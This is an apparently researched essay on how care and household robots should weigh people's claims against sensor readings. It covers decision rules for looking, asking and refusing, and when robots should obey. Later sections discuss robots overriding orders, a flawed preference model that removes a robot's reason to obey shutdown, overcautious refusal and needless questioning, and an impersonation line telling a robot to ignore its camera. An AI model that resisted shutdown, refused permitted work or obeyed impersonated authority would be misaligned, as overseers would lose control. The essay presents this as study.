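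Children are a useful comparison for deciding how far a speaker's record on one topic should carry over to others. *How Children Learn From Others*, by Sobel and Finiasz, reviewed 63 papers on how children choose whom to learn words from and found that even the youngest groups could be selective. In one experiment it describes, children also used people's accuracy in naming objects to judge those people's claims about what the objects were for. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe children as young as three who asked one person for a toy's name and another to repair it, because each had shown the relevant skill. But young children also expect nice people to be knowledgeable. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2019) combined results from multiple experiments and found that four- to six-year-olds chose a knowledgeable but unpleasant person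 over a pleasant but less knowledgeable one, while three-year-olds showed no such preference.

Like the older children, a robot should not treat a resident's politeness as evidence that their claims about the hob are reliable. It could keep separate counts for each topic and give less weight to results from related topics. If the one confirmed and three refuted claims were about when the resident took their pills, and the robot gave them a quarter of the usual weight, the hob record would go from Beta(8,2) to Beta(8.25,2.75), with a mean of 0.75.

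How much a speaker's past false claims should lower the AI's trust in a new one depends on why they were false. Someone with poor eyesight may misread both a dial and a pill label. A bad vantage point affects only the claims made from it, so someone who was wrong about the hob from the hallway may be right when standing next to it. A past lie is a reason to doubt other claims that the speaker has the same motive to lie about. A person who denies a fall because they fear losing their independence may deny leaving the hob on for the same reason, but has no such reason to lie about the weather.

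A speaker's confidence can also help if the robot has learned how well it predicts that speaker's accuracy. *Developmental shifts in the use of accuracy and calibration* (2026) found that adults considered how well people's confidence matched their knowledge, while four-year-olds relied on past accuracy alone. If one resident is usually right when they say "I'm sure" and another is no more accurate then than at other times, the robot should give extra weight to a claim made with that phrase only when it comes from the first resident.

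### Testimonial injustice

Giving someone's word too little weight can wrong them as well as lead to a bad decision. Miranda Fricker (not the Elizabeth Fricker discussed earlier) calls this testimonial injustice when it results from prejudice about the speaker's social identity. In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, Pozzi (2023) notes, for example, that clinicians often underestimate women's pain, and that they often undertreat Black patients because of false beliefs about how much pain they can endure. On Fricker's account, this wrongs the patients as people who know things, in addition to any harm from poor treatment.

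Fricker defines prejudice as a judgment that resists contrary evidence because the person making it is emotionally invested in it. Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, uses this definition to argue that giving someone less credibility is not necessarily unjust, since some people are less reliable on some subjects. A robot presumably has no emotional investment in its estimates, and a Beta record responds to evidence. But its starting counts may reflect the prejudices of the robot's designers or of the people who labelled its data. Pozzi also cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that institutions can exclude people's testimony without anyone deciding to do so. A fixed discount in a robot's software could have the same effect in every home where the robot works.

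### Age, accent or a diagnosis as a prior

The case for using facts about a group is that ignoring real differences makes the robot less accurate. Suppose people with a certain stage of dementia say "off" for half of the hobs that are on. In the earlier example, an error rate that high raised the chance that the hob was on from 49% to 71%. A robot that ignored the diagnosis would underestimate the danger to someone who may be less able to cope with a fire.

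The main objection is that a group average may fit an individual badly. People with the same diagnosis can have very different abilities, and someone whose dementia affects their memory of this morning may still be able to see that a ring is glowing or feel that their hip hurts. Ian James Kidd and Havi Carel, whom Hummel quotes, describe a stereotype of ill people as too impaired or anxious to think straight. Giving less weight to everything people with dementia say would build that stereotype into the robot.

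A low starting estimate does less harm if the robot keeps testing it. Suppose the robot starts with a reliability estimate of Beta(8,2) for one resident, with a mean of 0.80, and Beta(5,5) for another, with a mean of 0.50. After each resident has had 36 claims confirmed and four refuted, the means are 0.88 and 0.82, so most of the gap has gone. But if the robot stops checking the second resident's claims because it expects them to be false, the resident has no way to close the gap.

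An accent is no evidence of what someone knows or whether they are honest. If the robot mishears someone because of their accent, the error is in its speech recogniser. Young children tend to favour people with a native accent, according to *Development of strategic social information seeking*, so a robot that learned from human judgments could pick up the same bias.

Age is mostly a proxy for things the robot can observe more directly, such as whether the speaker can see what they are describing. A four-year-old may be unreliable about the hob because they can't see the top of it. If an 80-year-old is standing over the dial, the robot doesn't need to trust their report less because of their age.

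A dementia diagnosis is the hardest case, because it can give the robot information it lacks when it first meets someone. Using the diagnosis seems defensible for claims that depend on recent memory, if researchers have measured the error rate for similar people and the starting counts are small enough for the person's own record to outweigh them. It would be much harder to justify for claims about pain, preferences or what the person can currently see. A later section describes tests that change only the speaker, which can show whether a robot discounts claims more widely than its designers intended.

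### Opioid risk scores and patients' accounts

Doctors in the United States already face a similar conflict between what a person says and what software reports. NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product, uses prescription records to score patients' risk of harm from opioids. Pozzi discusses the case of a patient called Kathryn. In July 2020, a hospital discharged her while she was still unwell, after her doctor referred to the high risk scores in her chart. Pharmacies also refused to serve her. Kathryn knew she had never misused drugs, but she could not overturn the score by saying so.

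Pozzi argues that doctors treat such scores as "markers of trustworthiness", using the number to decide whether to believe the patient. She objects that the score applies patterns from a population to an individual without considering that person's circumstances. It may also use information such as criminal history, which disadvantages groups that the police watch more closely. And because many doctors see the same score, a patient can't escape it by finding a less prejudiced doctor. Pozzi accepts that a doctor with valid reasons to distrust a patient may do so.

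Thomas Burns replies that human judgment has almost all the same faults. In *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, he argues that people could inspect and correct a well-designed model more easily than a doctor's private biases, though he concedes that the present scores may not meet that standard. Hummel objects more narrowly that doctors may follow the score because they trust computers too much, which is a mistake but need not be a prejudice against the patient. Even if Hummel is right that this isn't prejudice, Kathryn's account still received too little weight.

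How much weight the score deserves depends on its accuracy, which outsiders have struggled to check. Bamboo Health, the company behind the score, reports a precision of 0.75, meaning that 75 of every 100 patients it flags go on to have the outcome it predicts and 25 do not. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the score from the company's published description, using California's prescription records and a large set of insurance claims. Their models achieved a precision of between 0.01 and 0.32, so even the best was wrong about 68 of every 100 patients it flagged. The comparison is imperfect because Bamboo Health trained its model on overdose deaths, while Wang and colleagues had to predict other outcomes, such as treatment for opioid addiction. They do not claim that the original scores are wrong.

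The opioid score is also less direct than a thermal camera, which measures the heat of the ring that the resident is talking about. According to Wang and colleagues, the score's published inputs include a patient's doses and how many prescribers and pharmacies she uses. A patient with a complicated illness might see many doctors for good reasons, so these figures are only indirect evidence of whether she has misused drugs, and even weaker evidence of whether she is in pain. A robot that disbelieved a resident about the hob because of a diagnosis would be relying on similarly indirect evidence, even though it could look at the hob.

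Kathryn also had no effective way to correct her score. A household robot could let its residents correct theirs by showing them which of their claims it had counted as false and how it had checked each one. If the evidence against a claim turned out to come from a camera with a dirty lens, the robot could stop counting that claim as false and recalculate the resident's score.

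## When to act, look again or ask

Whether a robot should act on a claim depends on how much harm could follow if the claim is false, as well as on how likely it is to be true. In the earlier example where many rings were still hot from recent use, the camera read the hob as on, the resident said it was off, and there was an 86% chance that the resident was right. Those odds are good enough for updating a list of appliances in use, but not for wiping the hob with a wet cloth, because the robot would have a 14% chance of dragging the cloth across a live burner.

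A robot can account for the stakes by scoring how bad each possible mistake would be and multiplying that score by the chance of making the mistake. Decision theorists call the result the expected loss, and the robot chooses the option with the lowest one.

### The expected-loss rule

Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Yield*, apply this idea to people's corrections of a robot. Their method, GAVA (Grounded Advice Verification and Arbitration), first checks whether the robot's observations already settle the claim. If they don't, it compares four options: accepting the claim, rejecting it, inspecting the world and asking the speaker. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, then:

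*expected loss of accepting = (1 − p) × cost of a false acceptance*

*expected loss of rejecting = p × cost of a wrong rejection*

The only downside of an inspection that always reveals the truth is the effort it takes. GAVA therefore inspects if that downside is smaller than the downside of the best alternative.

Suppose wiping a live ring carries a loss of 100, leaving a cold hob dirty a loss of 1, and going over to check the hob a loss of 0.2. Only the ratios between these losses matter. With *p* at 0.86, the robot should look. If each mistake carried a loss of 1, it should accept the claim without looking.

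| Option | Expected loss if a false acceptance costs 100 | Expected loss if it costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept "the hob is off" | 14 | 0.14 |
| Reject it | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Look | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the higher cost, the robot should look when the hob has a 20% to 99.8% chance of being off. Below 20%, it should leave the hob alone without checking, because a look would probably confirm that it is on. Above 99.8%, the remaining danger is too small to justify looking.

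### What another look is worth

The value of information is how much an observation is expected to reduce the loss. *Enter the Mind Palace* (2025), a study of robots that answer questions about buildings, defines it as the expected loss from the best action now, minus the average expected loss from the best action after the observation. This value is zero if no possible result would change the action. For example, a robot that will leave the hob until tomorrow whatever it finds gains nothing by checking it, however unsure the robot is.

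In the hob example, the best option without looking is to reject the claim, which has an expected loss of 0.86. A look that is certain to settle the question removes that loss but adds a loss of 0.2. If a pan might block the view, looking is still worthwhile as long as it has at least a 23% chance of settling the question (0.2 ÷ 0.86).

A look that can give the wrong answer is a bigger problem. Suppose the look is wrong 5% of the time, whether the hob is on or off. If the robot follows the result, its expected loss is 0.74, nearly all of it from cases where the hob is on but looks off. Looking itself adds 0.2, for a total of 0.94, which is worse than leaving the hob alone. If the look is wrong only 1% of the time, the total falls to 0.35 and looking is the best option again. When one mistake is this much worse than the other, a mediocre check may not be worth making. GAVA's calculation leaves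 this out because it assumes that an inspection reveals either the truth or nothing. Cheng and colleagues say that a robot with noisy sensors would need a fuller model, which they did not test.

The same arithmetic applies to asking. GAVA's formula for a question includes the loss from asking it, the chance of getting no useful reply and the chance that the reply is wrong. If asking adds 0.5 to the expected loss and the reply is wrong 5% of the time, the total is 1.24, so the robot should neither ask nor wipe. If the reply is wrong 1% of the time, the total falls to 0.65.

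The formula also assumes that replies are equally accurate whether the original claim was true or false. That is doubtful when the robot asks the person who made the claim, because someone who is mistaken will probably repeat the mistake. "Could you check the dial for me?" is a better question than "Is the hob off?" because it asks the person to look.

A robot also needs to know when to stop looking. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review, warns that another view can add delay, energy use or physical risk without changing the outcome, and that stopping too early leaves the robot without information it needs. It recommends basing the decision on what the next view is likely to change, not only on a fixed number of views. Chen and colleagues note that the value of a piece of evidence depends on what would have happened without it, so designers need paired trials, replays from the same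 starting point or a validated simulator to estimate it.

### GAVA in a text-only simulation

Cheng and colleagues made such comparisons in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks that they ran entirely in text. The program reads a description of what is in front of it and chooses from a list of permitted commands. At 162 points near the start of different games, the researchers introduced a claim about where an object was. They wrote a true version of each claim and a false version that named another place within reach. They worded each version in three ways (neutral, doubtful and authoritative), making 972 interventions in all.

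In one game, the task was to put a saltshaker in a drawer, and the simulated person said the saltshaker was in cabinet 2. GAVA had no evidence either way, so it gave the claim a 50% chance of being true. The penalty for a mistake was 1, which made the expected penalty 0.5 whether GAVA accepted or rejected the claim. The penalty was 0.25 for asking a question and 0.10 for inspecting, so GAVA inspected. The cabinet was closed, which gave no evidence about its contents. GAVA then opened it, and the game listed a glass bottle and a plate. Because the game always lists everything visible in an open container, the saltshaker's absence from the list proved the claim false.

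GAVA and a rule that always inspects both judged every claim correctly in this test. A rule that accepted any claim naming a reachable place was right half the time, the same as accepting or rejecting every claim. GAVA scored perfectly because the game provides complete and truthful listings, which no camera does.

The researchers then removed GAVA's ability to treat a missing object as evidence. It still accepted true claims when it saw the object, but it could no longer reject false ones. It settled only half the claims, all correctly, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only settled claims. A household robot could have the same fault if it confirms claims by finding objects but never concludes from an empty shelf that something isn't there.

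A second set of tests continued each game after the claim, using only the neutral wording. Each action carried a penalty of 1, a question usually carried 1.75, and a mistake about the claim carried 6. When the simulated person always answered correctly, GAVA's total penalty for actions and questions was slightly lower than that of the rule that always inspects. But GAVA did exactly as well as a much simpler rule, which inspects if the penalty for the expected number of steps is lower than the penalty for a question.

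The researchers next made the person fallible. Depending on the setting, between 45% and 95% of replies settled the question, and between 80% and 98% of those were correct. GAVA was given these rates and made no mistakes in 340 cases, while a version that treated replies as perfect was wrong in 7.6% of them. Using the rates lowered the combined penalty for effort and mistakes by an average of 0.41 per case, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The version that treated replies as perfect did better in the setting where asking took the least effort and replies were most reliable.

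GAVA saved more when it knew where objects usually are. Instead of starting every claim at 50%, this version counted how often the object had appeared in the claimed place and in the alternative place during training games, then calculated:

*p = (count for the claimed place + 1) ÷ (count for both places + 2)*

For example, if saltshakers had been in the cabinet eight times and in the drawer twice, a claim that one was in the cabinet would start at 75%. In the 340 cases, this method lowered the cost of actions and questions by an average of 0.49 and the total cost, including mistakes, by 0.42, but GAVA made four mistakes. The researchers then fixed the method and ran it on 308 further cases, where it lowered those costs by 0.60 and 0.52 and again made four mistakes.

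In those 308 cases, a rule that used the same counts but immediately accepted or rejected every claim made 32 mistakes, so gathering more evidence clearly helped. It is less clear that the evidence had to come from inspection. Another rule used the same counts, was given the reliability of the replies, and could ask but not inspect. Its average loss per case was 0.21 higher than GAVA's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 higher to 0.22 lower, and the two rules tied at 63 of the 77 points tested. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this shows neither that inspecting is better than well-calibrated asking nor that the two are equally good.

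The object counts would be harder to use in a real kitchen. The program compared the claimed place with the one known alternative, which a robot usually would not have. People also have most reason to mention where something is when it is not in its usual place, which is when a robot relying on counts would be most likely to doubt them. The study used no cameras, physical robots or human participants, and the program received each claim already converted into a standard form. Every method also finished every task, so a mistake about a claim wasted some effort but caused no damage.

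### Missing facts and missing preferences

Liu and Yang tested looking and asking on a real robot arm with a camera on its hand. They distinguish two reasons why a robot may not know which object a person wants. It may be missing a fact that it can get by moving the camera, such as the title of a book whose spine faces away. Or it may be missing a preference that only the person can supply, such as which of three medicines they would like.

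The experiment compared four methods in each of nine tabletop scenes, for a total of 36 trials. The proposed method used a vision-language model to decide whether to move the camera, ask a question or choose an object. Another method chose immediately from the first view. The other two could ask questions but could not move the camera before choosing. One asked about a single candidate at a time, and the other listed all the candidates it could see.

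The method that could both look and ask chose correctly in all nine scenes. It asked three questions, two of them in the scenes where the person's preference was missing. The method that chose at once was right in two scenes. The two methods that could only ask were right in every scene except the two where the requested medicine was outside the first view.

One of those failures shows how asking too soon can produce a wrong answer. The robot had not yet seen the right box, so it asked about an object it could see, which it confusingly described as both black and a white medicine box. The person said yes, and the robot chose the wrong object. In another scene, the robot asked about "the object on the right with a colorful pattern", and the person answered by naming the medicine they wanted. The robot repeated its question because it could use only yes-or-no answers.

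Looking first also improved the questions, because after reading the labels the robot could ask for a medicine by name instead of by position or pattern. In one scene, though, the robot took 16 new views to find the first volume of a series, which each of the question-only methods identified with one question. The study did not weigh the burden of a new view against that of a question, so it does not show which was the better choice. With only one trial per method in each scene, it also cannot give reliable success rates.

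The people in these trials mostly knew what they wanted and said nothing the camera contradicted. Liu and Yang say that their work does not address conflicts between what a user says and what the robot sees. They add that such a conflict need not mean either is wrong, because the user may know something about an object's history that its appearance doesn't reveal. In their view, a robot facing a conflict would have to judge how reliable each source is, then decide whether to look again, ask, find another check or put off the choice.

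In a disagreement about the hob, the robot should still distinguish facts from preferences. It should normally look before asking whether the ring is on, since that is a fact, but it should ask whether the resident would rather have the hob wiped later, since that is a preference.

### What a question costs the person

Every question takes some of the person's time and attention. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* treats human attention as a limited resource and recommends asking when a question can settle the matter with less effort than further sensing. Asking can therefore be better even for facts the robot could check itself. For example, asking what is at the back of a cupboard may be less trouble for everyone than having the robot empty it to find out.

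*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* calculates when a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task should act on its own diagnosis and when it should ask a person what went wrong. The right repair carries a penalty of 1, and choosing the wrong one first adds 10. Asking a question adds 3. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80%, the averages are 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act. The break-even point is about 59%. It rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is 1 and falls to 24% if it is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

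The robot may also have a sensor that makes asking unnecessary. In a simulation where objects slipped from the gripper, a simple program could identify the cause 99% of the time from the robot's force measurements, compared with 55% for the best program using camera images. Part of the gap arose because the simulated images did not show how heavy or slippery the objects were. Even so, a robot with force measurements should use them before it interrupts anyone with a question.

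How much a reply helps depends on whether the robot understands it. The scripted person in this study normally named the cause in the same words as the robot's list of options. When the researchers used more natural wording, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy fell from 79% to 54% for one vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, and from 77% to 48% for another, Cosmos3-Nano. It barely changed for the other two models in this test. The study's two main models also never asked an open question such as "what went wrong?" They mostly asked the person to confirm a cause, usually one they already favoured. A robot that believes its camera would make the same mistake if it asked "The hob's on, isn't it?"

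Each additional question tends to help less. In *SAIN* (2026), a study of robots that search for objects by talking to a person, one question asking for information gave most of the benefit of a longer dialogue. Allowing more questions raised the success rate further, but interrupted the person more. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) assigns each type of question a penalty based on how informative its answers usually are. This discourages a robot from getting the person to do its job, but it does not measure the burden on the person. "Which room is it in?" may be very informative and take a second to answer, while checking a dial may mean getting up from a chair.

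None of the penalties for asking a question in these studies is based on measurements of how much people mind being asked. The right penalty probably also varies with the time of day and the number of questions the person has already answered. Someone who has already confirmed ten times this week that the hob is off may get more annoyed by the question and start saying "yes" without looking, which would make the answer less accurate.

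A question that causes little delay on its own can cause long delays when many robots ask at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some replies came late, which added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the incident an "operational management failure", apparently as opposed to a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. A fixed penalty per question would not account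 for this problem, because each car's request lengthened the wait for the others.

### Whether models follow the costs

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* told six open language models the penalty for each mistake and let them decide whether to ask. None changed how often it asked when the penalty for asking changed. Three asked every time, even when the penalty for a question was as high as for a wrong repair. Llama-3.2 asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the penalty for a question was low. The models' stated confidence did not indicate whether they were right. The paper therefore recommends basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy and explicit penalties.

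*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) compares the two approaches directly, though for instructions rather than claims. Its program estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then calculates whether to carry it out, ask or refuse. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, and 1 for asking about a clear one. Asking about an unsafe one has a penalty of 2, because a person who insists might persuade the robot to go ahead. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, then under these penalties the robot should carry it out only when it is at least 95% likely to be clear, refuse when it is more than 60% likely to be unsafe, and otherwise ask.

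Derner tested this in text with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. On household instructions, the average penalty was 0.28 with the calculation, 0.57 when the prompt stated the penalties, and 0.83 when it did not. With the calculation, none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests was carried out, even when the scripted person replied, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead."

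This caution meant more questions and delays. The calculation led to questions about 29% of the household instructions and immediate action on 72% of the clear ones, compared with 23% and 92% for a plain prompt. The calculation also had the advantage of learning from 432 labelled examples and using eleven model outputs for each decision instead of one. In new settings, such as a factory cell, only two of the six model versions did clearly better with the calculation than with the costs stated. Calculating the decision therefore seems most useful where designers have examples from the robot's own environment. It also lets them change a cost without retraining.

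### Claims that call for caution

Many safety rules make it easier to stop something than to start it. On Canadian railways, according to Transport Canada's *Signals*, "any object waved violently by anyone on or near the track" means stop. If a crew is unsure what a signal means, they must treat it as a stop signal. If a flagman stops a train, the crew must wait until the flagman tells them to proceed, so a passer-by cannot restart it.

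Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, has a similar rule for instructions. Claude should be more careful about instructions that unlock behaviour it would normally avoid than about those asking it to be more conservative. For example, a user might paste in an instruction not to swear, labelled as coming from the business running the service. Claude can comply without knowing who wrote it, because it would do the same if the user asked. Likewise, a robot that would pause at anyone's request does not need to check that a warning is true before pausing.

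For claims, the rule would require less support for a warning than for a reassurance. The expected-loss calculation gives this result without a separate rule. With the losses in the hob example and no chance to look, the robot should act on "the hob is off" only if that is more than 99% likely to be true, but on "the hob is on" if that is more than 1% likely. If it can look at a loss of 0.2, it should check a warning that has even a 1% chance of being true.

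The case for the rule assumes that ignoring a true warning does much more harm than heeding a false one, that the cautious action is safe and easy to reverse, and that false warnings are not too common. A robot that leaves the hob alone can wipe it tomorrow, but it cannot undo a fire. If ignoring a true warning does 100 times as much harm as heeding a false one, heeding warnings is worthwhile even if only one in 100 is true. If it does only 10 times as much harm, at least one in 11 must be true.

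Stopping is not always safe. Koopman told Fortune that driverless cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure, but a stopped car can block a road. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns about what hundreds of stationary robotaxis could do to a city's roads during an earthquake, flood or fire. False alarms also use up other people's time. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Los Angeles firefighters opening a robotaxi's door to check on a passenger who had dozed off. Anthropic similarly says that unhelpfulness from Claude is never automatically safe, and it lists asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs among the faults to avoid.

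It can also be unclear whether believing a claim is the cautious choice. If someone tells a care robot, "She's already had her pills," she misses a dose if the robot wrongly believes this, and may take a double dose if it wrongly doesn't. Which mistake is worse depends on the medicine, so a rule that always favours withholding could be dangerous. Similarly, "the hob is on" can be a warning, but if the robot's job is to keep a pan of soup simmering, it means that nothing needs doing.

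People could also use false warnings to stall a robot. A teenager who discovers that "there's someone behind you!" always stops a delivery robot could hold it in place all afternoon. Some people would give false warnings for what they think is a good reason, like the participant who lied to steer a drone away from a town. If the robot responded by ignoring warnings from strangers, it would eventually ignore a true one.

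A better defence is to let a warning from anyone trigger a brief pause and a look, but not an indefinite stop. If someone warns that a person is behind the robot, and it looks with a clear view and finds nobody, the same warning from the same speaker a few seconds later gives it little reason to look again. A warning about something it can't see, such as a gas leak, is harder to check, and the robot may need to call someone who can. That person can be wrong too, as in the robotaxi case in the next section.

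Whatever rule the robot follows, caution should affect its actions and not its beliefs. A robot that leaves the hob alone because of a 14% risk should still record the risk as 14%. If it raised the figure to be safe and then multiplied it by the harm a fire would do, it would count the same danger twice. It should tell the resident "I can't be sure the hob is off" rather than "the hob is on", which is probably false.

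## Who decides when the disagreement remains

Suppose the robot has looked at the hob again and asked the resident to check the dial. The camera still shows the hob as on, but the resident still says it is off and now orders the robot to wipe it. The robot needs both a belief about whether the hob is on and a rule for whose judgment determines what it does.

### Believing a person and obeying them

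A claim gives the robot evidence, while an order gives it a reason to act if the speaker has the right to give that order. A robot can therefore obey someone it doubts. If a resident shouts "Stop, the floor's wet!", the robot can stop even if it thinks the floor is dry. It can also refuse an order from someone it believes. If a resident says the hob is off and asks the robot to wipe it, the robot might accept that the hob is off but decline because the ring is still too hot for the cloth.

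As with warnings, the robot can act on most orders to stop without settling the disagreement. Before it obeys an order to go ahead, it should work out what would happen if the claim behind the order were false.

Obeying should not change what the robot believes. Suppose a homeowner insists that the hob is off, and the robot obeys and wipes it. If the robot also changed its record to "off", it might later tell another resident that the hob was safe to touch. It should record both that the owner says the hob is off and that the camera reads it as on.

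A person's authority affects whether the robot should follow their orders, but not whether their claims are true. Owning a hob gives someone a say in when the robot cleans it, but doesn't make them better at reading the dial. A six-year-old with no authority over the robot may be right that a ring is glowing.

### A robot that refused to walk off a table

A robot at Tufts University handled some of these questions separately. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions for accepting an order. The robot must know how to carry it out, be physically able to, be free to do it now, have an obligation to the speaker, and break no rule by complying.

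In one demonstration, a person told Nao, a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a table, to walk forward. Its sonar detected no surface ahead, so it refused and gave that as the reason. The person repeated the order, and the robot replied that walking forward was unsafe. The person then said, "I will catch you." The robot said "Okay", and when the person gave the order again, it walked forward.

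The robot's software adopts a goal if the robot has an obligation to the speaker and nothing permits it to refuse. One rule permits refusal if the action might harm anyone, including the robot. Under another rule, walking a metre forward is possibly harmful if there is no support ahead, unless an exception applies. The promise to catch the robot served as an exception.

The person never disputed the sonar reading. "I will catch you" is consistent with there being no table ahead, just as "I turned it off two minutes ago" is consistent with a hot ring. The promise changed what the robot could expect to happen after it stepped off the edge. But the paper doesn't describe any check on whether the person was close enough to catch the robot, or had ever caught it before. The demonstration therefore shows that the robot could respond to a reason, but doesn't show that it could judge whether the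 reason was good.

Ackerman's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* describes two further demonstrations. In one, a person orders the robot to walk into a wall that the person knows is not solid. This is closer to the dispute about the hob, because the person knows something that the robot's sensors have missed. In the other, the robot refuses an order because the speaker lacks the authority to give it. A robot could combine the two by accepting a stranger's claim that the wall is not solid, after testing it, but walking through only when its owner gives the order.

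Scheutz later stated the rule about harm more generally in Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'* (2016). It lets a robot decline any instructed action that could possibly cause harm. In one of his examples, the owner of a robot car tells it to reverse while a dog is asleep behind it. The rule works well there, but almost anything a robot does could possibly cause harm. Even a hob with a 0.1% chance of being on could start a fire. A robot that refused whenever this rule allowed it to would be useless, so it also needs the expected-loss calculation to decide which risks justify a refusal.

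### A mathematical model of obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) uses a mathematical model to show when disobedience helps the person giving the orders. In the model, the person and the robot want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much each feature of it matters. In a home, these features might include cleanliness, quiet and speed. At each step, the robot observes the state of the world and the person's order, then chooses an action.

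The person can make mistakes, but makes costly ones less often:

*probability of giving an order ∝ e^(value of the ordered action ÷ β)*

β measures how erratic the person is. If one of two possible orders is worth 2 points more than the other, someone with a β of 2 gives the better order 73% of the time, and someone with a β of 0.5 gives it 98% of the time.

Milli and colleagues compare two robots. One follows every order, while the other estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and does whatever best satisfies them. They prove that the second robot does at least as well on average as the first if its model of the person is correct. The second robot will follow every order only if the person never makes a mistake. For example, if someone has asked for quiet on fifty evenings and then mistakenly starts the vacuum cleaner at midnight, the robot already has good evidence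 of what they want.

If a robot's model of a person's preferences leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that follows every order. For instance, a robot whose model doesn't account for a sleeping baby might run the vacuum cleaner after being told to leave it off. Irrelevant features make the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues suggest including too many features rather than too few. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

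Ryan Carey later used the same kind of model to show how a programmer's mistake about the person's possible preferences can remove a robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. He argued that such commands should work even if only one small, verified part of the system is correct. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but add that operators should not accept every refusal, because machines are sometimes wrong too.

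The model doesn't cover disagreements about facts, because it assumes the robot always observes the true state of the world. Suppose the hob is cold but the camera reads 200°C, and the resident orders the robot to wipe it. A robot using this model would assume the hob was hot. It could conclude that the resident had made a mistake, or cared more about cleaning the hob than about avoiding a burning cloth, but not that its own camera was wrong. To include that possibility, the model would have to treat the state of the hob as uncertain and the order as evidence about both the hob and the resident's preferences.

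### What Anthropic's constitution says about oversight

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also favours human control for now. Under it, Claude should generally prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI when its aims conflict, because imperfect training may give a model mistaken beliefs or flawed values that it is unaware of.

Claude can accept oversight and still disagree about what is true, raise objections, and decline to help with something it considers wrong. But it should not use deception or sabotage to get its way, or resist a legitimate attempt to stop or correct it. A robot that followed the same principles could tell the resident that it still thought the hob was on and refuse to wipe it, but it should not stop the resident from switching the robot off.

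Under the constitution, Claude should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, since someone might impersonate the company to gain its authority. A similar rule would help a robot respond to a stranger who says "I'm from the manufacturer, so ignore your camera," but it would not help the robot decide whether a resident or a thermal camera is right about a hob, because nobody doubts who the resident is.

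The constitution applies to Claude models for general use, and Anthropic says that some models built for specialised uses do not fully fit it. The constitution would therefore cover a general-use Claude model that planned a robot's actions, but it might not cover a model built specifically to control robots. It would not cover separate software that interprets the thermal image or moves the arm.

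### What driverless car companies promise

Companies that run driverless vehicles have already had to decide whether the vehicle or a person makes the final decision, because their vehicles sometimes ask remote staff for help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of these companies how this remote help works. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied that its remote specialists can only provide information or advice, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The other companies' replies are similar, with some differences in what the remote staff can do.

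| Company | What remote staff can do | What the vehicle does with their input |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Acts on it only if it finds a safe way |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices outside pre-approved behaviour | Can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another path | Does not proceed if it detects a safety risk |
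| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Overrides input that could create a risk |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Must grant access before staff can drive it directly |
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | Can use or reject it |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Does not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or is unsafe |

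Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has never used the tool outside training.

### The case for the onboard system

One argument for letting the vehicle make the final decision is that a remote person cannot respond quickly enough. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between its cars and its US centres, and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The person then needs time to look and answer, so the exchange takes seconds. A car travelling at 35 mph covers about 47 metres in three seconds, which is too far if a child has run into the road.

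A quick response matters much less once the car has stopped. According to Motional's letter, its vehicles usually request help when they are stationary or moving very slowly. So although the need for speed is a strong reason to let the onboard system decide when to brake, it is a weak reason to let it decide when to set off again.

The vehicle's information is also more recent than a remote person's, which helps when the scene is changing. If a cyclist appears after a remote agent has suggested a path, the car may be the only one to detect the cyclist in time. But new readings can repeat an old error if, for example, a camera's lens is greasy.

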